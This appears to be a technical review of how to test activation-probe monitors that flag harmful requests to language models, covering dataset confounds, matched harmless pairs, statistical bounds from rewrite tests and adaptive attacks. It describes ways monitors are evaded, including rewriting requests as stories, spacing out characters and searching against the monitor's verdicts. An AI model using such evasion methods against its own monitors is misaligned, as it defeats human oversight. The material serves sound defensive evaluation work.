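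The choice of training data may explain some of this. Alpaca is mostly instructions and ForbiddenQuestions is mostly questions, so a probe could separate them fairly well by treating questions as harmful. It would then miss the harmful requests in AdvBench, which are written as instructions. The results are also accuracies at one fixed threshold, so they don't show whether the harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones.

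Wang and colleagues compared the word-count classifiers with the probes only on familiar datasets, so their study can't show whether probes handle a change of source better than word counts do. Tsatsos says the word-count classifiers also failed on new data, but this comparison didn't test that.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes under much more favorable conditions, with 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts. As in the typing-error study, each dataset was left out of training in turn. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. On three other models, the drop was between 0.080 and 0.165. At the default threshold, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts when each dataset was left out of training.

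Several of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts partly by recognizing which dataset they came from. Fomin trained a second classifier on the same layer's activations to identify a prompt's dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Trying to fix the problem by deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset made detection on new datasets slightly worse on average, though it helped on some and did serious damage on others. This suggests that the information the probe uses to detect harm partly overlaps with the information that identifies the dataset. Six other standard remedies didn't close the gap either.

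Rewording doesn't remove the traces of a prompt's origin, since paraphrased AdvBench requests still cover the same range of subjects and are just as blunt. The tester should train both the probe and the text-only baseline without the test's source dataset, because a baseline trained on it would have an unfair advantage.

Fomin also compared the probe with Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. On plainly harmful requests from datasets left out of training, the probe caught 69.7% and flagged 6.8% of harmless traffic. Llama Guard caught 97.4% and flagged 3.0%. This comparison is useful for deciding which filter to buy or build, but it provides little evidence about whether the probe does more than count words, because Llama Guard itself does far more than count words.

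### Harmless requests on the same topic

Testing a monitor on datasets left out of its training does not remove topic as a cue, because in any dataset most harmful requests concern weapons, drugs, fraud or hacking, and most ordinary ones don't. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which standard probes reacted to discussion of game strategy as if it were real harmful intent.

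Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with 450 pairs of requests. Each pair has a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic, in a similar form. For example, someone who wants to deploy malware and someone analysing it during an authorized investigation may use much the same vocabulary. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labeled every pair by hand. The main set, Twin-70, has 70 pairs, and three further sets have 120, 217 and 43.

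Schwarz built a simple probe for each of five models by averaging the activations of 100 AdvBench requests, averaging those of 100 Alpaca instructions, and using the difference between the two averages as the weights w. For each number in the activation, the probe took the largest value across all the tokens in the request, rather than the value at a single token. Schwarz set the threshold at the score that 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests exceeded. The probes were then applied to new data without further changes, first to a broad test of 320 AdvBench requests and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest, and then to the pairs.

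| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, Twin-70 | Harmful requests caught | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

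The monitors caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless twins. On the three other sets, they caught 84% to 100% of the harmful requests and blocked 47% to 100% of the harmless ones.

The Llama monitor flagged 139 of the 140 requests in Twin-70, including almost all the harmless twins, so it hardly distinguishes between requests on the same topic. A rewrite test would probably not reveal this flaw. Rewording harmful requests without changing their topic would be unlikely to get many of them past such a monitor, and the tester might take the near-zero miss rate as evidence that it responds to the meaning of a request.

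XSTest would not have exposed this. At the same thresholds, the five monitors blocked at most 1.2% of its safe prompts, even though those prompts contain alarming words. The probes in *False Sense of Security* blocked 40% to 80% of them, which shows how much the result depends on the training data and the threshold. A question about killing a Python process contains an alarming word, but it doesn't test whether a monitor blocks legitimate questions about dangerous topics, such as malware analysis. The harmless half of the test should therefore look like the legitimate work that the monitor's users do.

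### Why a different threshold doesn't fix it

The harmful request usually scored higher than the harmless one in the same pair, in 58 of the 70 pairs for Llama and 62 to 65 for the other models. A single threshold could still fail to separate harmful from harmless requests, because some topics score higher overall than others. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 for malware, and 5 and 4 for fraud. A threshold of 4.5 catches both harmful requests but also blocks the harmless malware request, while a threshold of 8.5 blocks nothing harmless but misses the harmful fraud request.

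To measure how much a better threshold could help, Schwarz chose one using some of the pairs and tested it on the others. The average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still 23% to 33%, where guessing would give 50%. Schwarz reserves the name "Entanglement Wall" for probes that rank broad data almost perfectly but lose more than 0.10 of AUROC on the pairs, still have an average error above 20% with the new threshold, and have a confirmed problem at the original threshold. Each criterion had to hold with 95% confidence. The Llama probe and the two Mistral probes met all the criteria, while the evidence on the two Qwen probes was mixed.

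Other types of probe, trained on the same 200 requests, made a different mistake and missed many harmful requests. Schwarz tried logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on each model. At thresholds set by the same rule, they blocked only 0% to 21% of the harmless twins, but they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. Logistic regression ranked the requests somewhat better than the original probes did, with an AUROC of 0.799 to 0.893. None of the 15 combinations of probe and model achieved both good detection and a tolerable false-alarm rate.

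The pairs have weaknesses. They are synthetic, and only Schwarz labeled them. A separate language model's labels matched 94.2% of Schwarz's, and dropping the disputed pairs changed the results only slightly. But the model rated the two requests in a pair as having the same form in only 72.1% of its assessments, so many pairs differ in more than what they ask for. Two of the five models studied are unofficial versions altered to refuse less, although the pattern also appeared in the unaltered models.

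The sets are also too small to measure rare errors precisely. If a monitor flagged none of 70 harmless twins, its true false-alarm rate on such requests could still be about 5%.

### Word counts on the same pairs

Activation probes held up better than text-only baselines on Twin-70, where topic doesn't reveal which requests are harmful. Schwarz trained two such baselines, one on words and one on strings of characters, using the same 200 AdvBench and Alpaca requests as the probes. The baselines also did very well on the broad test, with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987. On Twin-70 they fell to 0.535 and 0.567, close to guessing, while the activation probes fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes had learned a good deal from the training requests that word statistics did not capture, and it still helped when topic was no longer informative.

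This supports the more hopeful reading of Tsatsos's XSTest results. It also fills part of the gap left by *False Sense of Security*, since both kinds of classifier were tested on unfamiliar data and the probes performed better. A probe can therefore detect more than vocabulary and still be unreliable for deciding whether to block a request.

The baselines did much better when trained on some of the pairs and tested on the others, reaching an AUROC of about 0.955. The harmful and harmless twins must therefore still differ in their wording, in ways that a word counter can learn from examples. A probe trained on pairs has access to the same cues, so it needs to beat 0.955, rather than the chance level of 0.5, to show that it detects more than vocabulary. In a separate analysis of Twin-70, Schwarz found no measurable gain from adding activation-based predictions to text-based ones.

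### Training on closer examples

Activation probes also improved when they were trained on the pairs. Simple classifiers on three of the models reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. When Schwarz applied classifiers trained on Twin-70 to the sets of 120 and 217 pairs, they still scored 0.930 to 0.982. The activations evidently contain enough information to separate most twins. Training a probe to distinguish AdvBench from Alpaca doesn't require it to use that information, because topic alone separates the two datasets.

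Labeled twins take a lot of work to produce, so it would help if broader, better training data could replace them. Schwarz collected 4,082 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories and used them to fit two more elaborate probes, which account for how the numbers in an activation vary together. With thresholds set on part of this collection, the probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in Twin-70 and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless twins, far below the earlier 69% or more. On the other three sets, they blocked 5% to 14% of the harmless requests but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones.

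It isn't clear what produced the improvement, because the type of probe, the way it combined tokens and the formatting of the prompts all changed along with the training data. Schwarz also chose these two probes knowing that they ranked the pairs well, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

Kale and Vishwanath isolated the effect of the data more cleanly, though they studied planted instructions rather than harmful requests. Each of their harmless twins is the same moment in the same task without the planted text. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these twins across six models, and a different classifier trained on the same data flagged 59%. When they included twins and other closely matched harmless examples in that classifier's training data, it flagged only 17% of the twins. The share of harmless notices in the attack's format that it flagged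 also fell, from 95% to 11%.

The retrained probes kept part of their gain on applications they had not seen. They flagged a median of only 6% of twins there, but at the default threshold they also caught fewer attacks written as plain text, 58% against 95% for the standard probes. A test that measured only false alarms would not have shown this drop. The same training data also improved a text-only filter, so an operator who gets better results from matched examples shouldn't assume that reading activations caused the improvement. Kale and Vishwanath did not study attackers who adapt to the probe.

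### A formatting test with a confound

*The Entanglement Wall* also includes something close to a rewrite test. Schwarz altered each request in 151 pairs by either putting spaces between the characters or adding an underscore after every letter. The Qwen 2.5 32B probe's AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732 with spaces and to 0.721 with underscores.

To check that the model could still understand the requests, Schwarz showed it both requests in each pair and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. It chose correctly about 98% of the time with or without the changes. The probe had originally flagged 135 harmful requests from pairs that the model always judged correctly. Of these, 50 fell below the threshold with spaces and 45 with underscores.

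The probe used only the first 64 tokens of each request, while the model received the full text. Both changes broke words into many more tokens, which pushed every request past that limit and cut off the end of the probe's input. Some of the missed requests may have been harmful only because of the part that was cut off, so the misses may not mean that the probe failed on text the model could still interpret.

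Schwarz tested a milder change that spaced out only common function words. AUROC was 0.821, and only one of 138 requests fell below the threshold. This doesn't settle the matter, because just eight of those requests exceeded 64 tokens. Raising the limit to cover every altered request would remove the confound. Cutting the original requests to the same words the probe received from the altered ones would also make the comparison fair.

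Schwarz had fixed the changes in advance, so the test was non-adaptive, and warns that they "do not establish robustness to adaptive attackers".

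## Working out what a pass rules out

An opponent who can see a monitor's scores needs only one wording that gets past it. How much we can learn about such an opponent from a rewrite test depends on whether the monitor passed or failed.

### Why a failure carries over and a pass does not

Take one harmful request, and let A be the set of all wordings that still make it. A tester's recipe produces rewrites from inside A. Let miss(r) be 1 if the monitor fails to flag the rewrite r, so that s(r) ≤ τ, and 0 if the monitor flags it. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so

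largest miss(r) in A ≥ average miss(r) over the tester's rewrites.

In the baking example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.05. The inequality holds for every request, so it also holds for the average over many requests. If a monitor misses 5% of rewrites in a non-adaptive test, then at least 5% of the tested requests have a wording that gets past it, and an opponent who can use any wording in A can succeed on at least that share.

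There is no such limit in the other direction. Even if the monitor flags every rewrite in the test, the largest miss(r) in A could still be 1, because A contains wordings that the recipe rarely or never produces.

The same reasoning applies to image classifiers. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define adversarial risk as the average loss when each input is replaced by the worst one nearby. Any method of searching for bad inputs gives only a lower bound on this risk. One published defence kept 75% accuracy under the search used in its original evaluation, but its accuracy fell to zero when they retested it with a stronger search. Rewording requests without looking at the monitor's scores is a much weaker method than either search, so its lower bound could be far below the true risk.

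A failure carries over to the harder test only if that test uses the same threshold or a higher one. A rewrite that scores 1.5 gets past a threshold of 2.5, but the monitor will catch it if the operator later lowers the threshold to 1. Such a change is realistic, because Tsatsos found that a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another and advises operators to recalibrate on their own data. A tester who has kept the scores can recount the misses at the new threshold.

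A rewrite must also keep the harmful request to count as part of A. Uesato and colleagues handle this for images by considering only changes too small to alter the true label, but text has no equally simple measure of distance. An opponent also needs the model to answer. Suppose a monitor misses 50 of 1,000 rewrites, but 20 of the 50 no longer contain the harmful request and the model refuses another 10. Only the remaining 20 would be useful to an opponent, so the lower bound is about 2%, not 5%.

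### How many clean rewrites it takes

Suppose a monitor flags all 300 rewrites in a test, and each one is an independent draw from the recipe. The true miss rate p for that recipe may still be above zero. The chance of 300 rewrites without a miss is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which is about 4.9% when p is 1%, and smaller for any higher p. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is no more than about 1%. Gao's figure of 299 harmless examples comes from the same calculation, applied to false alarms instead of misses.

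A quick approximation, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. Drug-safety specialists use it when a clinical trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that such a trial gives an upper limit on the risk but doesn't show that the drug is free of the side effect.

A limit of 1% is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate is 1% and somebody sends 100 independent rewrites, the chance that at least one gets through is

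1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Someone who rewords a request 100 times, without optimizing the wording or seeing the monitor's scores, may still get at least one version past the monitor. To keep the chance of that to 5%, the miss rate would have to be about 0.051%. A tester would need about 5,800 rewrites with no misses to establish that rate with 95% confidence, and the number of rewrites needed grows in proportion to the number of tries.

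| Independent tries | Miss rate that keeps the chance of any miss at 5% | Clean rewrites needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | about 58 |
| 10 | 0.51% | about 580 |
| 100 | 0.051% | about 5,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | about 58,000 |

In these figures, a single miss counts as a defeat. In practice, an operator would have plenty of chances to block the sender during 99 flagged attempts, so the number of tries to plan for depends on how quickly the operator reacts.

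Testing more rewrites still leaves most possible wordings untested. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of the population reports no burglaries. That would be good evidence that burglary is at least rare, because few people are left who could report one. Similar coverage is hard to reach with rewrites because there are so many. If each of 12 words in a request has two synonyms, there are 3¹² = 531,441 wordings even without changing the sentence structure, and 5,800 rewrites would cover about 1% of them.

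The bound also applies only to the method that produced the rewrites. If the monitor catches all 5,800 back-translated requests, a tester knows that back-translation rarely gets past it but has learned nothing certain about slang.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, can use more information than a count of misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce some rare behaviour, then extrapolates how the risk grows with the number of queries, for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. A tester could try something similar with a monitor's lowest scores on harmful requests, which would distinguish a monitor that barely caught several rewrites from one that caught them all comfortably. But the forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries, and an opponent who selects wordings by their scores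 violates that assumption. The paper also mentions optimization as another way to find rare behaviours, and notes that each approach depends on its own assumptions about what will generalize.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a forecast of this kind on 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries. Forecasts from a random 30% of the 7,725 prompts reliably predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. If the split was by individual paraphrase, as the description suggests, almost every query had paraphrases on both sides, which makes the forecast easier than one for entirely new requests.

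### Misses that cluster in a few requests

Because rewrites of the same request are not independent, very different monitors can have the same average miss rate. Suppose a tester writes ten rewrites for each of 200 harmful prompts, and the monitor misses 40 of the 2,000, an average miss rate of 2%. The 40 misses could be all ten rewrites of four prompts, or one rewrite from each of 40 prompts. The any-miss rate, the share of prompts with at least one miss, is 2% in the first case and 20% in the second.

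If every rewrite had its own independent 2% chance of a miss, the expected any-miss rate would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

An observed rate near this figure suggests that the misses depend on details of the wording. A rate near 2% suggests that the monitor has trouble with a few particular requests, however people word them.

With 100 rewrites per prompt instead of ten, the any-miss rate would rise to about 87% if misses were independent, but would stay at 2% if they all came from four prompts that the monitor never catches. The 63% calculated above also assumes that each try has an independent 1% chance of getting past the monitor. If the monitor instead misses 1% of requests in every wording and catches the rest in every wording, rewording a particular request 100 times would not change whether it is caught.

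The any-miss rate lies between the average and the worst case:

average miss rate ≤ any-miss rate ≤ worst-case miss rate.

The any-miss rate is a better lower bound for the harder test than the average miss rate is. It can only rise as the tester adds rewrites, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many rewrites were tried and of what kinds. A monitor with an any-miss rate of 10% over five rewrites is not necessarily better than one with 15% over 50.

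Clustering also weakens a perfect result. If the monitor misses none of the 2,000 rewrites, treating them as independent gives a 95% upper limit on the miss rate of 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If the ten rewrites of a prompt always succeed or fail together, the tester has only 200 independent trials, and the limit is 1.5%. The safe approach is to count each prompt as one trial, which fails if the monitor misses any of the ten rewrites. None of the 200 trials failed, so the tester can be 95% confident that the monitor would miss at least one of ten such rewrites for at most 1.5% of prompts. The prompts still have to be independent, which they aren't if somebody produced them from a few templates.

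### Random and aimed changes to an activation

Counting misses treats the monitor as a black box. With a linear probe, one can calculate why a probe that does very well on random changes can still fail easily.

Suppose a probe reads an activation of 4,096 numbers and its weight vector w has norm 1. A harmful request scores 1 above the threshold, so its margin is 1. If a change moves the request's activation by a vector δ of norm 10, the score changes by w·δ, which is 10 times the cosine of the angle between w and δ.

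If δ points in a random direction, its squared length of 100 is on average spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions, one of which is w. The squared change in the score therefore averages 100/4,096, and the standard deviation is

10/√4,096 = 10/64 ≈ 0.16.

A request gets past the monitor only if its score falls by 1, or 6.4 standard deviations. A random change has less than a one in ten billion chance of lowering the score that much. A change that points directly against w always reaches the threshold with a length of only 1, a tenth the length of the random changes.

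Suppose a tester tries a million random changes of length 10. The most damaging one will probably lower the score by about 0.76, so the tester will see no misses, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of three in a million on the miss rate. That limit is correct for random changes of this length, but an aimed change of length 1 would still succeed.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove a general version of this. For a small, fixed share of random changes to alter a linear classifier's decision, those changes must be longer than the shortest change that alters it by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions and a share of 1%, their bounds put the factor between about 20 and 44. Direct calculation gives 64/2.33, or about 27.5, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more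 than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean.

They also measured the gap on real data, using a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fours from fives. With every image scaled to length 1, the shortest change that altered the classifier's decision had an average length of 0.08. Random changes could reach an average length of 0.97, about 12 times as long, before 1% of them altered the decision. Standard images of this kind have 28 × 28 pixels, and 28/2.33 is also about 12, so the theory fits well.

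High accuracy doesn't guarantee a large margin. In another example from the same work, each image contains one vertical or horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can identify every image correctly by adding up the pixels. With 2,500 pixels, changing each one by 0.002 is enough to alter the decision, even though the line is brighter than its background by 1. A probe might similarly rely on a faint cue that happens to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and it would then pass any rewrite test that left the cue in place.

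A linear probe's average margin is also limited. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common and the probe classifies them all correctly, the average distance from an activation to the threshold is at most half the distance between the average harmful activation and the average harmless one. This limit follows from another theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, and a tester can calculate it from recorded activations. If ordinary rewrites move activations much further than the limit, most of that movement must be in directions that don't affect the score, or the monitor would fail often.

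### When an opponent controls a few directions

Few real opponents would have complete control over an activation, but they don't need it. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies an intermediate case called semi-random noise, in which the opponent finds the most damaging combination of k randomly chosen directions.

Only the part of w that lies within those k directions is any use to the opponent. In 4,096 dimensions, that part has a typical length of √(k/4,096), so the largest reduction in score from a change of length 10 is about

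10 √(k/4,096).

This equals 1 when k is 40.96. If the opponent can combine about 41 random directions, or 1% of the total, they can reach the threshold with a change no larger than the random changes that almost never reached it.

| Directions the opponent can combine | Typical largest drop from a change of length 10 | Length needed for a drop of 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.16 | 64 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 20 |
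| 41 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 410 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 4,096 | 10 | 1 |

The figure of 41 is a typical value. About half of random sets of 41 directions would fall slightly short, while about 95% of sets of 58 would be enough.

As a general rule, if an opponent controls k out of d directions, semi-random changes have to be √(d/k) times as long as the worst-case change. An opponent who controls 1% of the directions therefore needs a change 10 times as long. The proof for linear classifiers extends to others if the boundary between their decisions is close to flat. In the 2016 study's tests on four image-recognition networks, with k as small as a hundredth of d, the average length needed was never more than 10% above the formula's prediction. A tester can't assume the same for a probe more complex than a linear one, since the result depends on the shape of that probe's boundary.

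The directions can also be built from meaningful patterns instead of being chosen at random. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", written at various sizes and positions across an image. The best combination still changed the network's answer, even though it was too faint to see.

### Tolerating a small share of misses

A tester may reasonably want more than a good average without demanding that no wording ever succeeds. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a standard between the two, called probabilistic robustness. Applied to a monitor, it starts with a tolerance ρ, such as 1%. The monitor is robust on a particular request if a random rewrite r satisfies

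Pr(s(r) ≤ τ) ≤ ρ.

The overall result is the share of requests on which this holds. Robey and colleagues defined the standard for small numerical changes to an input. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, extend it to any kind of input and any set of changes, which can include rewording. They call the source of the changes a "lazy adversary" because it picks one at random instead of searching for the worst.

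This standard can rank monitors differently from the any-miss rate. In the example with 40 misses, suppose the observed share of missed rewrites is exact for each prompt and the tester tolerates a share of up to 10%. The monitor that missed one rewrite of each of 40 prompts meets the standard on all 200 prompts, while the one that missed every rewrite of four prompts meets it on 196. The first monitor is better for an operator worried about requests that go undetected however they are worded, and the second is better against someone who keeps rewording the same request.

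Robey and colleagues also trained image classifiers to meet their standard and compared them with others on a common set of small color photographs. They reported the share of images that each classifier identified correctly.

| Training | Unchanged images | At least 99% of random changes to the image | Changes found by a search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Against changes found by a search | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
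| For probabilistic robustness | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Of the three classifiers, the one trained for probabilistic robustness did best on random changes and worst against a search. Robey and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that training against the worst case sacrifices ordinary accuracy to protect against a few rare events. That is a good argument when the changes come from careless typing or from people phrasing things differently, but not when an opponent can make the rare event happen every time.

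This standard can remain much weaker than the worst-case one even when the tolerance ρ is tiny. In an idealized problem with two overlapping clouds of points, Robey and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy at any fixed tolerance above zero disappears as the number of dimensions grows, but the loss at zero tolerance remains. The linear probe above meets the standard at a tolerance of one in ten billion against random changes of length 10, yet an aimed change of length 1 still reaches the threshold.

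Testing against a small tolerance takes many rewrites because the standard applies to each request separately. Showing that the miss rate for one request is below 1% takes about 300 rewrites of that request with no misses, so 200 requests would need about 60,000. Ten rewrites of a request with no misses show only that its miss rate is below about 26%.

### What changes when the input is text

The figures of 0.16 and 41 illustrate the gap between random and optimized changes. They don't predict any real monitor's failure rate, because they rely on assumptions about activations that don't hold for text.

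One assumption is that an opponent can move an activation anywhere, but someone who writes prompts can only produce activations that the model computes from some sequence of tokens. There may be no text that moves the activation directly against w by a length of 1, or the only such text may no longer make the harmful request. The worst case over rewrites could therefore be much milder than the geometry suggests. This restriction makes attacks harder, but it isn't a reliable defence, because attackers have found text that defeats activation monitors.

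The calculation also assumes that ordinary rewording moves activations in random directions. It probably doesn't, and even a slight tendency to move against w would make misses much more likely. If changes of length 10 are tilted 3.7° from perpendicular to w, towards the threshold, the average score falls by 0.64. Random variation then has to lower the score by only another 0.36, and the chance of a miss rises from less than one in ten billion to about 1%. With a tilt of 5.7°, half of all rewrites would get past the monitor.

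A probe's weight vector w probably aligns to some degree with the shifts in activations that rewording causes. The probes in *False Sense of Security* relied heavily on phrasing, so their w must partly follow differences in phrasing, which are what a rewrite changes. David and colleagues found that typing errors sharply rotated activations near the end of a message, but they leave open whether those rotations share a common direction.

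Activations may also vary mainly along far fewer than 4,096 directions. If the rewrites and w both lay within the same 400 directions, the standard deviation of the score change would be 10/√400, or 0.5. A fall of 1 would then be only two standard deviations, and about 2.3% of rewrites would get past the monitor even if rewriting had no tendency to lower the score.

A tester can check how far real rewrites depart from the random case by recording, for each kind of rewrite, how far the activation moved and how much the score changed, with w scaled to length 1. If movements of length 10 change the score by about zero on average, with a standard deviation near 0.16, the rewrites behave like random changes for this probe. A clearly negative average or a much larger spread means that rewording affects what the probe measures, which is a useful early warning even if the test has not yet produced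 a miss. A result close to random would still not rule out the worst case.

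## Judging a test whose inputs were optimized against the monitor

Sampling rewrites can bound how often one recipe gets past a monitor, but finding the most damaging wording takes a deliberate search. Describing a 2024 study by Bailey and colleagues, Aremu and colleagues say that attackers can find harmful inputs whose activations a monitor classifies as harmless. Most operators won't run such a search themselves, so they will have to work out from someone else's report what the results mean for their own monitor.

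A successful attack shows that the monitor can be evaded and gives some idea of how much work it took. A failed attack could mean either that the monitor is strong or that the search was weak. A 5% success rate across requests could come from one try per request by someone who had never seen the monitor, or from thousands of tries by someone with a complete copy of it.

### What the report has to disclose

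A reader needs five facts to interpret the result:

- Whether the monitor's output guided the choice of inputs, which is what makes a test adaptive.
- What the tester could see. Some testers have only a substitute that they trained themselves, while others have the monitor's verdicts, its numerical scores or all its weights. A monitor that withstands a tester with a substitute may still fail against one who has the weights.
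- How many attempts the tester made on each request, including attempts made while developing the attack, and whether one success among many counts as a success for that request.
- The threshold, and the share of harmless requests that the monitor flagged at that threshold. A monitor can resist almost any attack by flagging nearly everything.
- Whether the model still gave a harmful answer, because a miss is no use to an attacker without one.

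### When a miss counts as a success

Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, count a reworded prompt as a success only if the monitor fails to flag it and the model's answer is at least as harmful as a baseline answer. The baseline is the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the request as originally worded. An automatic rater compares the two answers. A rewording that removes the harmful request doesn't count, because the model's answer will be harmless.

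This definition measures the monitor and the model's own refusals together. If the monitor misses a prompt and the model then refuses it, the attack has failed, but the monitor has still made a mistake, which would matter if the operator later switched to a model that refuses less. A report should therefore give both the share of prompts that the monitor missed and the share that the monitor missed and the model answered harmfully.

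The test also needs a rule for scoring missing answers. Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to improve the instructions for their attacking model, and at first they counted a missing answer as a success. The search sometimes exploited this by producing prompts so long that they crashed the servers, so the researchers changed the rule to count a missing answer as a failure.

The definition also helps classify Kramár and colleagues' "Adaptive Red Teaming" set of attacks rewritten as stories. The automated search raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. Success requires getting past the monitor, so the search evidently used the monitor's verdicts, and the set is adaptive in a limited sense. The verdicts shaped the general instructions for rewriting, but nobody used them to choose among several rewrites of the same request. They then tested 16 classifiers on the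 same set. The search presumably used only one monitor's verdicts, so the test was effectively non-adaptive for most of the 16.

### The Gemini probe on unfamiliar inputs

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes weighted averages over short stretches of text and uses the highest one. They compared it with other probes and with language models prompted to act as classifiers. The table shows the share of attacks that three of these classifiers missed.

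| Type of attack | Selected probe | Linear probe, average over all tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Short requests with known jailbreaks applied | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Short requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

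The selected probe missed fewer requests with known jailbreaks than plain requests, but it missed about five times as many when a model rewrote them as stories. A tester who had tried only the known jailbreaks would not have discovered this weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many stories as the probe, but it still missed a fifth of them.

These figures depend heavily on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on separate data to minimize a weighted sum of errors, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as misses. In an earlier version of the work, they gave misses a fifth of that weight. With the earlier weights, the same type of probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 70% of the stories instead of 42%.

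Another probe in the study missed only 14% of the stories, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

### Learning from failure or just trying again

Kramár and colleagues also ran a test in which the attacking model had ten turns to succeed on a request. After each turn, it received feedback on whether the monitor had flagged its prompt and whether the answer was harmful. They ran the whole process 20 times on each of 100 requests.

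They then estimated how well the attacker would have done by repeating its first turn without any feedback. If M of the 20 first turns succeeded on a request, the estimated chance of at least one success in T independent tries is

1 − (1 − M/20)ᵀ.

If four of the 20 succeeded, for example, the estimated chance of success within ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Added up over all 100 requests, these estimates were higher than the attacker's success with feedback for every number of turns above one.

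If anything, the estimate understates how often repetition succeeds. When none of the 20 first turns succeeded on a request, the formula gives a zero chance of success for any number of tries, although the true chance per try might be a few percent. Improving the attacker's instructions didn't change the result. Showing the attacker successful and failed prompts from other runs gave it only a negligible advantage over repetition.

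When an attacker adapts over ten turns and succeeds, the success may come entirely from having ten tries rather than from adapting. A control with the same number of independent tries can separate these effects. Kramár and colleagues point out that an earlier study of this kind of attack did not include that control.

The finding covers one style of attack, with at most ten turns, in one domain. The attacker received only pass-or-fail verdicts from the monitor, so the test doesn't show what someone could do with numerical scores or the probe's weights. It also doesn't show whether a longer search or a different use of the feedback would do better than repeated attempts. The result is therefore not good evidence that adaptive attacks in general are no stronger than repeated attempts.

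### The same defence under both kinds of test

Four recent studies each tested a defence both non-adaptively and adaptively, and two of those defences are monitors. Aremu and colleagues propose one of them, activation watermarking, in which the provider chooses a secret random direction and fine-tunes the model to move its activations towards that direction when it writes something harmful. The monitor measures how closely the activations align with that direction. It reads the model's response, whereas the probes discussed so far mostly read the request.

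*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) presents the other monitor, HyPE, which was built for systems that generate or retrieve images. HyPE flags a prompt if a text encoder places it too far from the region where harmless prompts usually fall. It doesn't read a chat model's activations, so its results are only indirect evidence about monitors that do.

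The remaining defences change the model's behaviour rather than flagging requests. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) trains a model on plain harmful requests paired with rewrites of them. The training makes the model's activations just before it replies to the rewrite match the original model's activations for the plain request. If the original model refused the plain request, the trained model should refuse the rewrite too. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and pushes its activations towards refusal while it runs.

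The table gives the main results. The first row is for an ordinary probe that Aremu and colleagues trained for comparison, using the same data and layers as the watermark.

| Defence | Type | What the result measures | Non-adaptive test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary probe | Monitor | Harmful responses missed | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | Monitor | Harmful responses missed | 68% | 37% |
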